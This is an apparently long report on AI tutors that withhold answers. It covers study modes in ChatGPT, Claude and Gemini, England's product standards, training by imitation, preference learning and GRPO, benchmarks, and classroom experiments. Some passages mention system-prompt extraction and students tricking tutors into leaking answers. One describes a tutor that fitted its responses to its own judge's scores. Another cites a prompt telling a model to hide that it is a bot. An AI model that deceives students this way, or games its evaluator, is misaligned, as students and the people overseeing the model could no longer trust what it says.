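When ChatGPT's study mode launched, Axios reported that a student who demands the answer gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn. OpenAI now warns in a help page updated in November 2026, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer. The company suggests that students ask for hints or a quiz instead, but this will only help students who don't want to be given the answer.

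On a computer, a student can leave the mode by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. Some universities that use ChatGPT Edu, the version for institutions, can require the mode so that students can't leave it this way. But the requirement doesn't cover custom versions of ChatGPT or chats inside projects, which are folders of related chats and files.

OpenAI steers younger users towards study mode more actively. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced that a version for 13- to 17-year-olds could recognise when a student seemed to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to study mode. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, updated in December, uses weaker wording, saying that reminders "may suggest" the mode. Teenagers or their parents can also schedule study hours, during which new chats start in study mode but existing chats stay as they were. Study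 hours are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A teenager can end a parent's control at any time by unlinking the two accounts, but the parent is notified.

*Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, Salman's guide for fellow students at Northeastern University, describes Anthropic's learning mode for Claude as a set of ready-made instructions for a project. If a student asks how to solve a calculus problem, Claude might ask what happens to the function as x approaches a certain value. It switches to direct help when a student explicitly asks for flashcards, a formula sheet or practice problems. Students can edit the instructions, so anyone who finds the questions tiresome can delete the lines that call for them. They can also open an ordinary chat, where Claude will give the derivative of ln(x) immediately.

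Google's *New study tools in the Gemini app to help you learn more* (2025) introduced Guided Learning as a mode of the Gemini chatbot that takes students through a subject step by step "instead of giving you an answer". In practice, it seems to rely on explanation as much as on questions. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini's Guided Learning feature makes AI actually check if you understand* describes a session in which Gemini offers several starting points for a topic, explains the one the student picks, and asks questions to check the student's understanding. If the student gets one wrong, Gemini explains the idea differently.

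*Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), the launch post by Google's head of learning, shows Guided Learning starting a physics homework problem with a step-by-step breakdown, while ordinary Gemini gives all the information at once. A student who wants the answer can therefore get it from the ordinary chat. At launch, schools could not require the mode because administrators had no controls for it, according to a copy of Google's announcement on Devicebase. In April 2026, students still turned it on themselves by clicking a button, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*.

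The students most tempted to copy an answer are also the most likely to avoid these modes or switch them off.

### Restrictions that students can't switch off

Mindjoy, a company that makes AI tutors for schools, lets the teacher decide how much the tutor withholds. Morgan, in *Which Socratic Mode is right for me*, explains the four settings:

| Setting | What the tutor gives |
|---|---|
| Off | Direct answers and full solutions |
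| Guided | Part of the answer or working, then a question that leaves the student to finish |
| Adaptive | Questions only, then partial answers if the student is trying but stuck |
| Socratic | One question per reply, plus any fact, formula or definition that the student couldn't work out |

Mindjoy recommends Adaptive for most tutors. Suppose a student has to find the gradient of the line through the points (1, 2) and (3, 8). The tutor asks what a gradient measures. The student answers that it measures how steep the line is, and tries 6, which is how far the line rises. If another question doesn't help, the tutor gives part of the working but never a full solution. It might say that the line also runs 2 units to the right, and ask how to combine the two numbers. Once the student thinks of dividing 6 by 2, the tutor goes back to asking questions.

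If the student stops trying and keeps typing "dunno" or "give me the answer", the tutor stops giving hints and encourages them to try. This prevents students from asking for hint after hint, as they could with older tutoring software. But a student who is lost may also type "dunno", and if the tutor mistakes them for someone who isn't trying, they get encouragement when they need a hint.

Morgan advises against the Socratic setting for revision, because a student who is stuck before an exam needs to move on. Morgan also warns teachers that the settings screen lists the wrong features for the Guided setting. According to the list, the tutor does calculations and answers directly, but it actually stops partway.

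SocraticAI, a tutor used in an introductory computer science course at Ashoka University in India, restricts what the student can send as well as what the tutor can reply (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025). Before getting help, a student must describe their approach and what confuses them, explain what they have already tried, and name the concept or detail they want to clear up. The program checks that the question is complete and relevant, and draws on the course materials for its reply. The student then has to write down what they learned or what is still unclear. If they are still confused, they can pass the whole conversation to an instructor.

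Each student gets eight queries a day. Ordinary software counts them, so a student can't persuade the tutor to answer a ninth. If the limit were only an instruction in the system prompt, a student might persuade the model to ignore it. The limit is crude, since a student who uses five queries on a misplaced bracket has only three left for a harder problem.

Over three weeks, students moved from complaints such as "My code doesn't work" to precise questions, like how a recursive function stops. About three quarters consistently wrote specific reflections. Sunil and Thakkar think this shows a change in how the students reasoned. But the form required precise questions, so students may only have learned how to fill it in. The study also had no comparison group, and three weeks of a programming course might have improved their questions anyway. Some students tried to bypass the reflection step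 or reword requests for solutions.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* is a set of product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply AI to schools and colleges in England. The department updated it on 19 January 2026, adding sections on cognitive development and manipulation, among others. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, traces part of the update to pupils who raised the idea of a "schools mode" in discussions about AI in education.

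By default, a product for learners shouldn't provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. The department expects it to:

- start with hints or partial steps and gradually give more detail, which the department calls progressive disclosure;
- ask the student for a first step, or for what they understand so far, before it explains anything;
- show a full solution only after a genuine attempt;
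- create friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a student can switch to a mode that gives solutions more freely.

The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as a review of what students already know. It also expects products to track cognitive offloading, which means students getting the system to think for them, and to show teachers how often students ask for this and how much they get. The signs include clicking a button that reveals the solution and pasting text into an answer box. Pasting is an unreliable sign, because a student who wrote a paragraph in another program would look the same as one who copied it.

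The manipulation standards rule out flattery, deception and unjustified confidence. They also bar tutors from pressing students to conform, with messages such as "Your peers have already completed this task", and from using guilt or fear to motivate them. Eedi's prompt template included an instruction not to let students know that the model was a bot, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on deception.

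Suppose a fourteen-year-old is using a tutor that follows all this guidance. The student pastes in a homework problem asking for the original price of a coat that costs £68 after a 15% discount, and adds "just give me the answer". The tutor logs this as a request to offload the work and asks what percentage of the original price is left after the discount.

The student ignores the question, adds 15% to £68, and offers £78.20. The tutor shouldn't call this brilliant, but it can suggest taking 15% off £78.20 to check whether the result is £68. The student gets £66.47, so they know that something is wrong but not what. The tutor then explains that the shop took the 15% off the original price, so £68 is 85% of that price, and asks what 1% would be.

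The student says it's late and asks for the answer again. Since they have made an attempt, the standards allow the tutor to show the whole solution, £68 ÷ 0.85 = £80, or give another hint instead. It shouldn't mention that the rest of the class has finished or make the student feel guilty about stopping. If the student tries to switch to a writing aid that gives answers freely, the product should slow them down or ask their teacher. The teacher's report will show two requests for the answer and one full solution.

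The hardest part to apply is the genuine attempt, which the department doesn't define. If the student had typed £50 at random, a lenient tutor would have given them the solution in return for a guess. A strict tutor might keep questioning a student who was doing their best, although the department also wants products to avoid persistent questioning with no clear teaching purpose. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* explains that the department is now collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice.

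Some current products don't fit the standards well. Study mode in its ordinary form fails the rule about switching, because pressing Backspace is enough to turn it off. Mindjoy's Adaptive setting is stricter than the department asks, because it never shows a full solution, no matter how many attempts the student has made. Davies suspects that many tools in schools fall short, partly because developers build them on models tuned for flattery and fast answers.

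The Department for Education publishes the standards as guidance, not law, and sets out no penalties for suppliers that ignore them. It uses "must" for some requirements, such as blocking harmful content, but only "expects" and "should" for those on cognitive development and manipulation. A government answer in Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, makes the whole set sound compulsory by calling them safeguards that developers "must meet". Some sections, such as those on privacy and filtering, overlap with binding law and list the legislation they could help suppliers or schools to follow. The sections on cognitive development and manipulation list no legislation. The pressure to follow them comes mainly from schools, which can refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet them.

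### Contested questions and the Education Act

The manipulation standards regulate how a tutor persuades, but not what it may persuade students to believe. Without flattering or frightening anyone, a tutor could give a fourteen-year-old three good arguments for compulsory voting, in a calm and modest tone, and never mention the case against it. A strict reader might call the account misleading, or point out that the Department for Education rules out "persuasive strategies" as well as manipulative ones. But a ban on all persuasion would also stop a tutor from convincing a student that smoking causes cancer. To apply the ban sensibly, a developer has to separate settled questions from contested ones, and the standards don't explain how.

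The rules about answers have the same gap. A tutor that followed them literally would respond with a hint when a worried student asked whether vaccines cause autism. A series of hints about compulsory voting would steer the student toward a view. The department also wants products to avoid phrases such as "I think", so that students don't mistake them for people. But Tillson argued, in the case of the Christian teacher, that "I believe" makes a claim easier to reject. A tutor that can't use such phrases but still gives its verdict on compulsory voting will state an opinion as though it were a fact. It would do better to give no verdict, but the standards don't require that.

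The Education Act 1996 gives schools in England legal duties on political questions. Section 406 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up at school or in activities the school organises. Both sections apply to schools that local authorities maintain. Academies, which the state funds but local authorities don't run, have similar duties under separate regulations.

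A balanced lesson can still treat some claims as settled. In 2007 a school governor named Stewart Dimmock asked the High Court to stop the government from distributing Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. The judge took "partisan" to mean one-sided and "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate. Schools could show the film as long as teachers had guidance pointing out its errors and one-sided passages. A teacher can therefore present the main findings of climate science as settled and still give both sides of an argument about carbon taxes.

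These duties fall on schools, not their suppliers, and an AI tutor makes the duties harder to carry out. A head teacher can read a textbook before buying it, but a tutor generates each answer afresh, and the answer may change with the wording of the question. A school could test the tutor with several wordings of the same political questions before buying it, then read a sample of the conversation logs that the product safety standards call for. Neither step would cover a pupil at home who asks ChatGPT about voting. In that case, the only rules on balance are likely to be the developer's own. A later section compares those rules with audits of what the models write.

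### What testers found in study mode

Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, tried ChatGPT's study mode just after its launch and saw it break several instructions that Willison had extracted. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) describes asking for help with the word "synecdoche" and getting a string of questions followed by a quiz, with no pause for a reply. When Furze played a bored student and asked what the point was, ChatGPT said that strong literature students ask such questions, a reply that would now count as flattery under England's standards.

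The choice of model mattered even more. Furze gave study mode an advanced maths problem using o3, a model for paying customers, and got a short prompt to recall related topics. With GPT-4o, the default for free users, ChatGPT answered the question, almost as it did with study mode off. OpenAI has changed its models since, and one person's test can't show how often this failure occurs, but it does show that instructions alone weren't enough to keep ChatGPT from giving the answer.

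Later testers had better results with narrow questions. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, and study mode flagged the error and gave steps to correct it (the power should be −5). It was worse at judging progress, and several times implied that the tester had mastered material when they hadn't. Weldon (2026), in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that a school principal asked for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men* and got questions about the characters instead. The student reviewer found that in long chats ChatGPT sometimes stopped teaching the way she had first asked.

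The Edutopia tester's most revealing trial was an essay on the contested question of whether social media is good or bad for society. Study mode said it would not write the essay and encouraged the tester to choose a side. When the tester chose "bad", it didn't ask why. It listed common criticisms of social media to pick from, then suggested a thesis sentence with three blanks for the reasons. The tester chose the conclusion and study mode supplied the reasons, which is the reverse of the equation tutor, where the conclusion is fixed and the student does the reasoning.

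When the tester submitted an opening paragraph, study mode criticised it fairly and then rewrote it as an example. The rewrite left out the tester's complaint that social media had made the world more polarised and less social, so a student who pasted it into their essay would have lost part of their own argument.

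## Training models to teach, and testing them on simulated students

Furze got a hint from one model in study mode and a near-complete answer from another, so a tutor's behaviour depends on the model as well as the prompt. A developer who wants a tutor to withhold answers reliably may have to train the model itself. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and they test most of the resulting tutors on other language models that play the student.

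### Why a helpful model answers at once

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly by having people, or other models, compare replies to the same message. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply the judges will prefer, and training pushes the assistant towards replies that score well. Someone comparing two replies to "solve 3x + 5 = 17" will usually prefer the one that solves it. Asking the student what to do to both sides may help them more, but the benefit comes several messages later, and the comparison doesn't cover those messages.

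*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models built for ordinary chat could identify good teaching. It used 482 cases in which an expert teacher had improved a novice tutor's reply. Novices tended to give the correct answer, which experts tended to replace with a hint or a question. The chat reward models scored the expert's version higher only slightly more often than chance. Training a model on such scores won't push it far towards the expert's way of teaching.

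A system prompt can do a lot to counter the habit. Macina and colleagues trained a small reward model on examples of teaching, and it picked the expert's reply 84% of the time. They then used it to compare models' replies with those of human teachers. GPT-4o won half of the comparisons when prompted only to reply as an experienced maths teacher, and 82% with a longer prompt to use nudges and guiding questions.

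The effect was weaker in longer conversations. GPT-4o fell from 82% to 70%, and three of Meta's Llama models, which had won between 63% and 70% with the longer prompt, fell below 50%. One possible reason is that an instruction at the top of a conversation has less influence on the model as the student types more. Macina and colleagues suggest that tutoring also gets harder, because a student who is still stuck after several simple questions needs something else. Their test can't separate these explanations, because each model wrote only the next reply in a conversation begun by a human tutor.

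### Imitating dialogues and following instructions

The most direct way to train a tutor is to have it copy examples. Training shows the model everything that came before each tutor message in a dialogue and adjusts the model to make that message more probable. SocraticLM, a maths tutor from 2024, learned this way from about 35,000 dialogues. Its developers produced them by having language models play a teacher, a student and a "dean", according to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026).

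SocraticLM learned to ask questions, but not always useful ones. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess its replies, and among those without factual errors, fewer than 5% clearly identified the student's mistake. Many were general questions about the problem. If a student mistakenly wrote 3x = 22, for example, the tutor might ask what they need to find. That question withholds the answer but doesn't help the student notice the mistake.

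Imitation can also damage other abilities. Macina and colleagues tested a version of SocraticLM built on a model for solving maths problems. Its share of wins against human teachers rose from 6% to 39%, but its accuracy on maths problems fell from 88% to 73%. It also got worse at telling correct student solutions from incorrect ones, which a tutor must do to ask its questions at the right times. Its score on that task fell from 0.43 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

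Google's LearnLM, which learned to follow teaching instructions from developers or teachers, avoided most of this damage. According to *LearnLM*, the instruction that opened each training conversation had to be specific. "Be a good tutor" doesn't help a model predict what the tutor will write next, so the model learns to ignore it. Google also mixed the teaching examples into the general training of its Gemini models so that LearnLM would keep its other abilities. The model used the instruction to determine when to teach and when to behave like an ordinary assistant.

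In the tests by Macina and colleagues, LearnLM solved 94% of the maths problems and was the only model that still taught well in longer conversations. However, it is built on a much larger model than SocraticLM, so the training method may not be the only reason for its better results.

In Google's own evaluation, experienced tutors played learners in 49 scenarios, and other education experts compared the conversations. On a measure derived from a seven-point scale, the experts preferred LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over the Gemini model it came from. The people playing learners already knew how to teach, so the ratings measure the quality of the tutoring, not how much anyone learned. A later classroom trial examined learning.

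### Learning from better and worse replies

Imitation training uses only good replies, while preference training also includes bad ones so that the model can learn what to avoid. To make pairs of replies, Petukhova and colleagues took incorrect solutions to maths problems and had GPT-5 write a good tutor's response to each. GPT-4.1 then spoiled each response in one way, for example by adding a factual error, missing the mistake, addressing the wrong misunderstanding, revealing the answer or making the wording confusing. For the student who wrote 3x = 22, the good reply might be "What did you do to the 5 on each side?" and the spoiled one "It should be 3x = 12, so x = 4."

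The researchers used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It trains the tutor to raise the probability of the good reply relative to the bad one, compared with a copy of the tutor from before this stage of training. If the good reply becomes twice as probable and the bad one half as probable, the ratio between them grows by a factor of four. The researchers made 29,390 pairs and gave those about clarity half the usual weight, because the supposedly confusing reply was often just a paraphrase.

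The results don't show a clear difference between preference training and imitation. GPT-5 judged only 13.7% of the starting model's replies to be free of factual errors. That model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Imitation raised the share to 59.7% and preference training to 60.1%. The tutor still often copied a wrong number, so the researchers added 20,000 pairs of replies in which the bad reply had altered numbers, and the share rose to 70.1%. All these versions were given the correct solution and told whether the student's answer was right.

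Ten annotators (students and professors, not schoolteachers) then compared replies without being told to favour either kind. They preferred the final tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases (19 of 35), and most often rejected GPT-5's replies for revealing the final answer. But they preferred the final tutor to the version trained only by imitation in 35.3% of cases; the rest were ties or losses.

### Practice with simulated students

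A tutor's reply may look good without helping the student progress, so some researchers train the model with reinforcement learning. The tutor receives a numerical reward for each reply and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Practising on children would be slow and possibly harmful, so another language model usually plays the student.

One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several replies to the same message. Each reply gets an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the others:

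advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the tutor produces four replies to the student who wrote 3x = 22. The rewards below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 20, and their mean is 10. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, so the standard deviation is 5.

| Tutor's reply | Invented reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
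|---|---|---|---|
| "x is 4." | 3 | −7 | −1.4 |
| "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 12." | 9 | −1 | −0.2 |
| "Check that line again." | 11 | +1 | +0.2 |
| "What did you do to the 5 on each side?" | 17 | +7 | +1.4 |

Training makes the question about the 5 more likely and the bare answer less likely, and has smaller effects on the other two replies. Because the scores are relative, training would still make the highest-scoring reply more likely even if all four gave the answer away. But if all four earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them.

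Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, used GRPO to train HeuristicEdu, a science tutor for Chinese primary school children. They started with a model of 7 billion parameters and had it imitate 797 dialogues, about half of them reconstructed from real children's conversations with a question-answering service. GRPO then compared eight replies at a time. The full reward had three parts:

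- A language model judged whether the reply called for more demanding thinking than the child's question did.
- A program looked for features that tend to keep children talking, such as analogies and open questions.
- A penalty for directness counted the key scientific terms that the tutor used before the child did, such as "photosynthesis" in a conversation about why plants need sunlight.

The parts for thinking and engagement each had a weight of 0.4, and the penalty 0.2. A second variant had no penalty. The researchers tested each tutor on 30 new questions, giving it up to four rounds of conversation with a model playing the child. The tutor succeeded if the simulated child stated the right concept and the tutor never used a listed term. Using such a term counted as leakage.

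| Tutor | Success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, no training as a tutor | 0% | 96.7% |
| 7-billion-parameter model with a Socratic prompt | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| The 7-billion model after imitation | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After imitation and GRPO, with the directness penalty | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| After imitation and GRPO, without the penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| A larger model with a Socratic prompt and limits on terms | 40.0% | 6.7% |

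The 72-billion-parameter model leaked a term in 29 of 30 conversations, so size alone doesn't make a model Socratic. But this isn't a fair test of whether training beats prompting, because that model apparently had no Socratic prompt. The larger model that did have one leaked a term in only two conversations, fewer than any trained tutor, but its simulated children reached the concept less often than the best trained tutor's did.

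Surprisingly, the best variant had no explicit penalty for giving the answer away. Wang and colleagues think the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words that make good hints, which counteracted the reward for engaging language. The penalty may also have been partly redundant, since replies that prompt the child to make a prediction seldom include the answer anyway.

This explains the lower success rate better than it explains the higher leakage, because a penalty for using certain words should make them rarer. The penalised tutor may have learned to open with vague hints, and then had to name the term when the child got stuck. GRPO scored single replies, whereas the test covered whole conversations.

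The difference could also be due to chance, since with 30 questions it amounts to 19 successes against 13 and four leaks against seven. The researchers also tried nine other settings and scored each by its success rate minus half its leakage rate. Every one of these with a penalty of at least 0.2 and an engagement weight of at most 0.4 scored below zero, yet the main run, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, scored 0.32. If results vary this much between runs, one comparison isn't enough to show that penalties for directness are harmful.

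In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded whole conversations about maths instead of single replies. Their simulator first lists what a student needs to know to solve the problem and which parts this student has mastered. It also gives the student five traits, including attention and perseverance. At each turn, it selects the student's action, such as attempting a step or asking for help, and then writes the message. The record of what the student knows changes during the conversation.

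When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving away the solution, questioning, adapting to the student and emotional support. A tutor that abandons the problem halfway scores zero on all eight. PEARL calculates a separate advantage for each quality and averages them, because if it summed the raw scores, the qualities whose scores vary most could dominate the training.

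PEARL's score for controlling leakage rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, according to an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average across all eight qualities rose from 69.1 to 84.2. In blind comparisons of conversations, teachers preferred PEARL to the model it came from about two-thirds of the time.

Before the researchers added a penalty for length, training lengthened conversations from about 7 rounds to nearly 17, while the judge's scores went up. A simulated student will answer questions about one problem for 17 rounds, but a real student with other homework probably won't. With the penalty, conversations went back to about 7 rounds.

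### How tests score a tutor

Leakage figures depend heavily on how leakage is defined. HeuristicEdu's test looks for listed words, so a tutor could explain that plants use light to make their food, giving away the whole idea, and the test would not count it as a leak. A tutor that waited for the child to work this out and then taught the word "photosynthesis" would fail, even though no child could deduce the word. PEARL's judge reads the whole conversation and allows a direct explanation once the student has made enough attempts or is persistently stuck. This is closer to England's product safety standards, but the result depends on what the judge counts as enough.

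*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) treats leakage as one item in a marking scheme. It has 1,490 examples from six science and maths subjects, each with its own scheme written by experts. A model has to explain something a student is confused about, give feedback on a student's work, or offer a hint. It earns 5 points for meeting an important criterion and 1 for a minor one, and loses 5 for a serious fault, such as giving the answer when the student wanted a hint. The score is the total divided by the points available.

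Suppose a scheme gives 5 points for identifying the student's mistake, 5 for a question that helps to correct it and 1 for an encouraging tone. A reply that identifies the mistake in an encouraging tone but asks no question scores 6 out of 11, or 55%. If it also reveals the answer, it loses 5 points and scores 1 out of 11, or 9%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the original tests on Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, with 55.65%. Muse Spark now leads the leaderboard with 68.55%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62%, though the newest models are missing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so a score of 56% doesn't mean that a model fails at nearly half of ordinary tutoring.

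MathTutorBench tests diagnosis separately from guidance, and shows that a model can solve a problem without being able to find the mistake in a student's solution. GPT-4o solved 90% of the maths problems but scored 0.37 out of 1 for locating a student's first wrong step, while LearnLM scored 0.57. MathTutorBench measures guidance by how often its reward model scores a tutor's reply above a human teacher's. The reward model learned to score questions and hints higher than answers.

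In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues object that tests like this reward the same behaviour whatever the student needs. Their own test, TutorMoments, uses transcripts of real tutoring sessions with American children. Experienced teachers marked moments when the student needed support, and others when the student was ready for something harder. A language model takes over from the human tutor at one of these moments and writes three replies. When the prompt asked only for great tutoring, models often gave too much support and rarely made the work harder. They did much better when the prompt explained when to give support and when to make the work harder.

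A tutor can give too much support by asking questions. In one session, a student said they didn't need help with a problem, but the human tutor still led them through every step with questions. A teacher who reviewed the session thought this had taken away the student's chance to make sense of the problem alone. A tutor can therefore get a perfect score for leakage and still do most of the reasoning. The right amount of help is often debatable, though. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed only 68% of the time.

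### What happens when models play the student and the judge

Simulated students are unusually cooperative. In PEARL's simulator, they showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9% of their messages and went off topic in 1.6%. Students in two older simulators showed no frustration. Specialists shown a real student's message beside one from PEARL's simulator identified the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual messages are therefore fairly convincing, but this doesn't show that simulated students learn as real ones do. Zhang and colleagues found their simulated students "unnaturally successful" at learning, even when these had access to the original student's transcript.

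Simulated students don't copy answers to finish early unless a researcher instructs them to. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) uses a simulated student that spends several turns trying to trick the tutor into revealing the solution, and *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how 11 models support students with challenging behaviour. Such tests can show whether a tutor gives in or responds sensibly, but not whether a bored student would quit after a few questions.

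*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated students a misunderstanding about maths, then told some tutors what it was and gave others a false diagnosis, which would be hard to justify with real children. After tutoring, the students solved a new problem 76.6% of the time when the tutor had the correct diagnosis and 80.8% when it had the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Without tutoring, they managed only 6.6%. Either the tutors ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students overcame the misunderstanding regardless of which diagnosis the tutor used.

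The same study compared five teaching methods, including Socratic questioning and direct instruction. Their success rates were all within 6.7 percentage points of one another. This might mean that asking and telling work equally well, that the simulated students responded to almost anything, or that the tutors didn't carry out the methods faithfully, and only tests with real students can settle which.

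The measured success rate also depended on the scoring method. Lee, Woo and colleagues scored 2,250 conversations in two ways. A program that looked for the exact answer in the student's final message counted 42.1% of them as successful, while a language model that accepted paraphrases and evidence of understanding counted 81.3%. Human annotators mostly agreed with the language model, so the program was missing many good answers. But even when a simulated student's answer is correctly scored, it may be weak evidence about real students.

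Judges are less dependable when they assess the teaching itself. PEARL's own judge, whose scores had guided the training, gave PEARL a higher average (92.9) than GPT-5.1 (91.8). The outside judge reversed the order, giving PEARL 84.2 and GPT-5.1 85.7, and human teachers also preferred GPT-5.1. Training had improved PEARL's teaching, but it had also fitted PEARL's responses to what its own judge scored highly.

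A judge may also share the faults of the tutor it assesses. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 rate whether tutors' replies gave students something useful to do next. GPT-5 passed 76% of its own replies, while a small model specialised in assessing tutors passed only 20% of them. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5 often revealed the full solution, which left the student with nothing to do. But the small model also passed 92% of SocraticLM's replies, including many questions that had little to do with the student's mistake.

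### Questions without an answer key

Almost all of this training and testing assumes that the tutor knows what conclusion the student should reach. HeuristicEdu succeeds when the child states a concept chosen in advance, and PEARL's judge has the correct answer to each maths problem. Newer tests are more varied but share this assumption. *MMTutorBench*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, tests tutors on 770 maths problems, and *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) covers maths from kindergarten to eighth grade.

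The same methods could do harm on a contested question. To train a tutor on compulsory voting with HeuristicEdu's test of success, a developer would have to choose a conclusion and reward the tutor when the student stated it. A tutor that got most students to say "voting should be compulsory" without saying it first would score well, with no leakage and a high success rate, but it would have learned to steer students. Rewarding the tutor only for good questions wouldn't prevent this, since good questions can steer students too.

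LearnLM's method is easier to adapt, because the developer's instruction describes how to teach and needn't name a conclusion. A developer could instruct the tutor to present the main positions on compulsory voting and challenge each equally, and raters could reward replies that did so. Raters would have to judge whether the challenges were equally strong, though, and those with strong views on voting might struggle to notice a bias towards their own side.

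## Experiments that compare asking with telling

Few experiments with real learners directly compare asking them questions with giving them explanations. Most compare an AI tutor with a textbook, a class or a human teacher, and the tutor differs from these in several ways besides asking questions.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, came closest to a direct test. They recruited 400 American adults online who couldn't write an equation for a simple problem, in which a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure and one side, along a river, needs no fence. The participants then practised on three related problems, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers and a fence made from materials at different prices. Everyone had to submit an equation before getting any feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

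- The first group saw the correct equation and nothing more.
- The second also saw a diagram and a pre-written explanation of why the equation was right.
- The third saw all of that and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from a language model about what they had done wrong.
- The fourth entered a chat with a Socratic tutor, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and questioned them after each mistake.

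In the gate problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how a 10-foot gate would change the amount of fencing, the participant subtracted a whole side and got x + 2y = 500 again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening". The participant saw the mistake and wrote the correct equation.

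The tutor's questions revealed that the participant wrote x + 2y = 500 because they thought a gate removes the side it is in. From the equation alone, they might just have been copying the pattern of the river problem. The tutor also gave a lot away in the last question by naming both the operation and the number, so the participant only had to put them in the right place. Similarly, the boy in Plato's *Meno* only had to count the halves once Socrates had drawn the diagonal.

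Ordinary software checked each equation, and if a participant still hadn't produced a correct one after six replies, the software switched the model to a prompt with instructions to state the answer and explain it. The model therefore didn't have to judge when a student had struggled long enough, unlike in ChatGPT's study mode, where the model makes that judgment for homework.

Participants in the Socratic group made 206 mistakes, and the tutor coached them to a correct equation after 131 of them (64%). All four groups then took a short test. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, and a challenge question combined several features, including some missing sides that nobody had practised.

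| Feedback | Harder versions of practised problems | Challenge question | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Pre-written explanation | 48% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 42% | 13.3 |

On the harder versions, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two explanation groups, an effect of 0.24 SD that was only just significant (p = .048). The groups did not differ reliably on the challenge question or on a fifth question that resembled the river problem.

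Asher and colleagues had predicted the opposite result, which is one reason to take this one seriously. Before collecting any data, they registered the prediction that the tutor would take much longer than explanations, feel more draining and teach no more. The tutor did take longer, but participants who used it found the session more interesting and less frustrating than those who read explanations did.

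The extra time is also the main reason for doubt. The Socratic group spent six minutes talking to the tutor, in which people in the explanation groups could have done two or three more problems at their usual pace, but the experiment didn't let them. They also couldn't retry problems they got wrong. The Socratic group's benefit may have come from trying again until the equation was right, which a program could require without asking any questions.

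Surprisingly, neither kind of explanation reliably beat showing only the correct answer, and adding sentences about each person's own mistake to the pre-written text had no measurable benefit. Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to use an explanation, so they learn as much by comparing their equation with the correct one.

### Hints against an unrestricted chatbot

Asher and colleagues decided when participants would see an explanation, but students using an ordinary chatbot can ask for the answer before trying the problem. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this option with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey.

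The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths for three year groups. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely matched one of the practice problems. The practice period was the only part that differed between classes:

- Control classes had their textbooks and notes.
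- A second set of classes also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short prompt to help with the problem.
- A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt.

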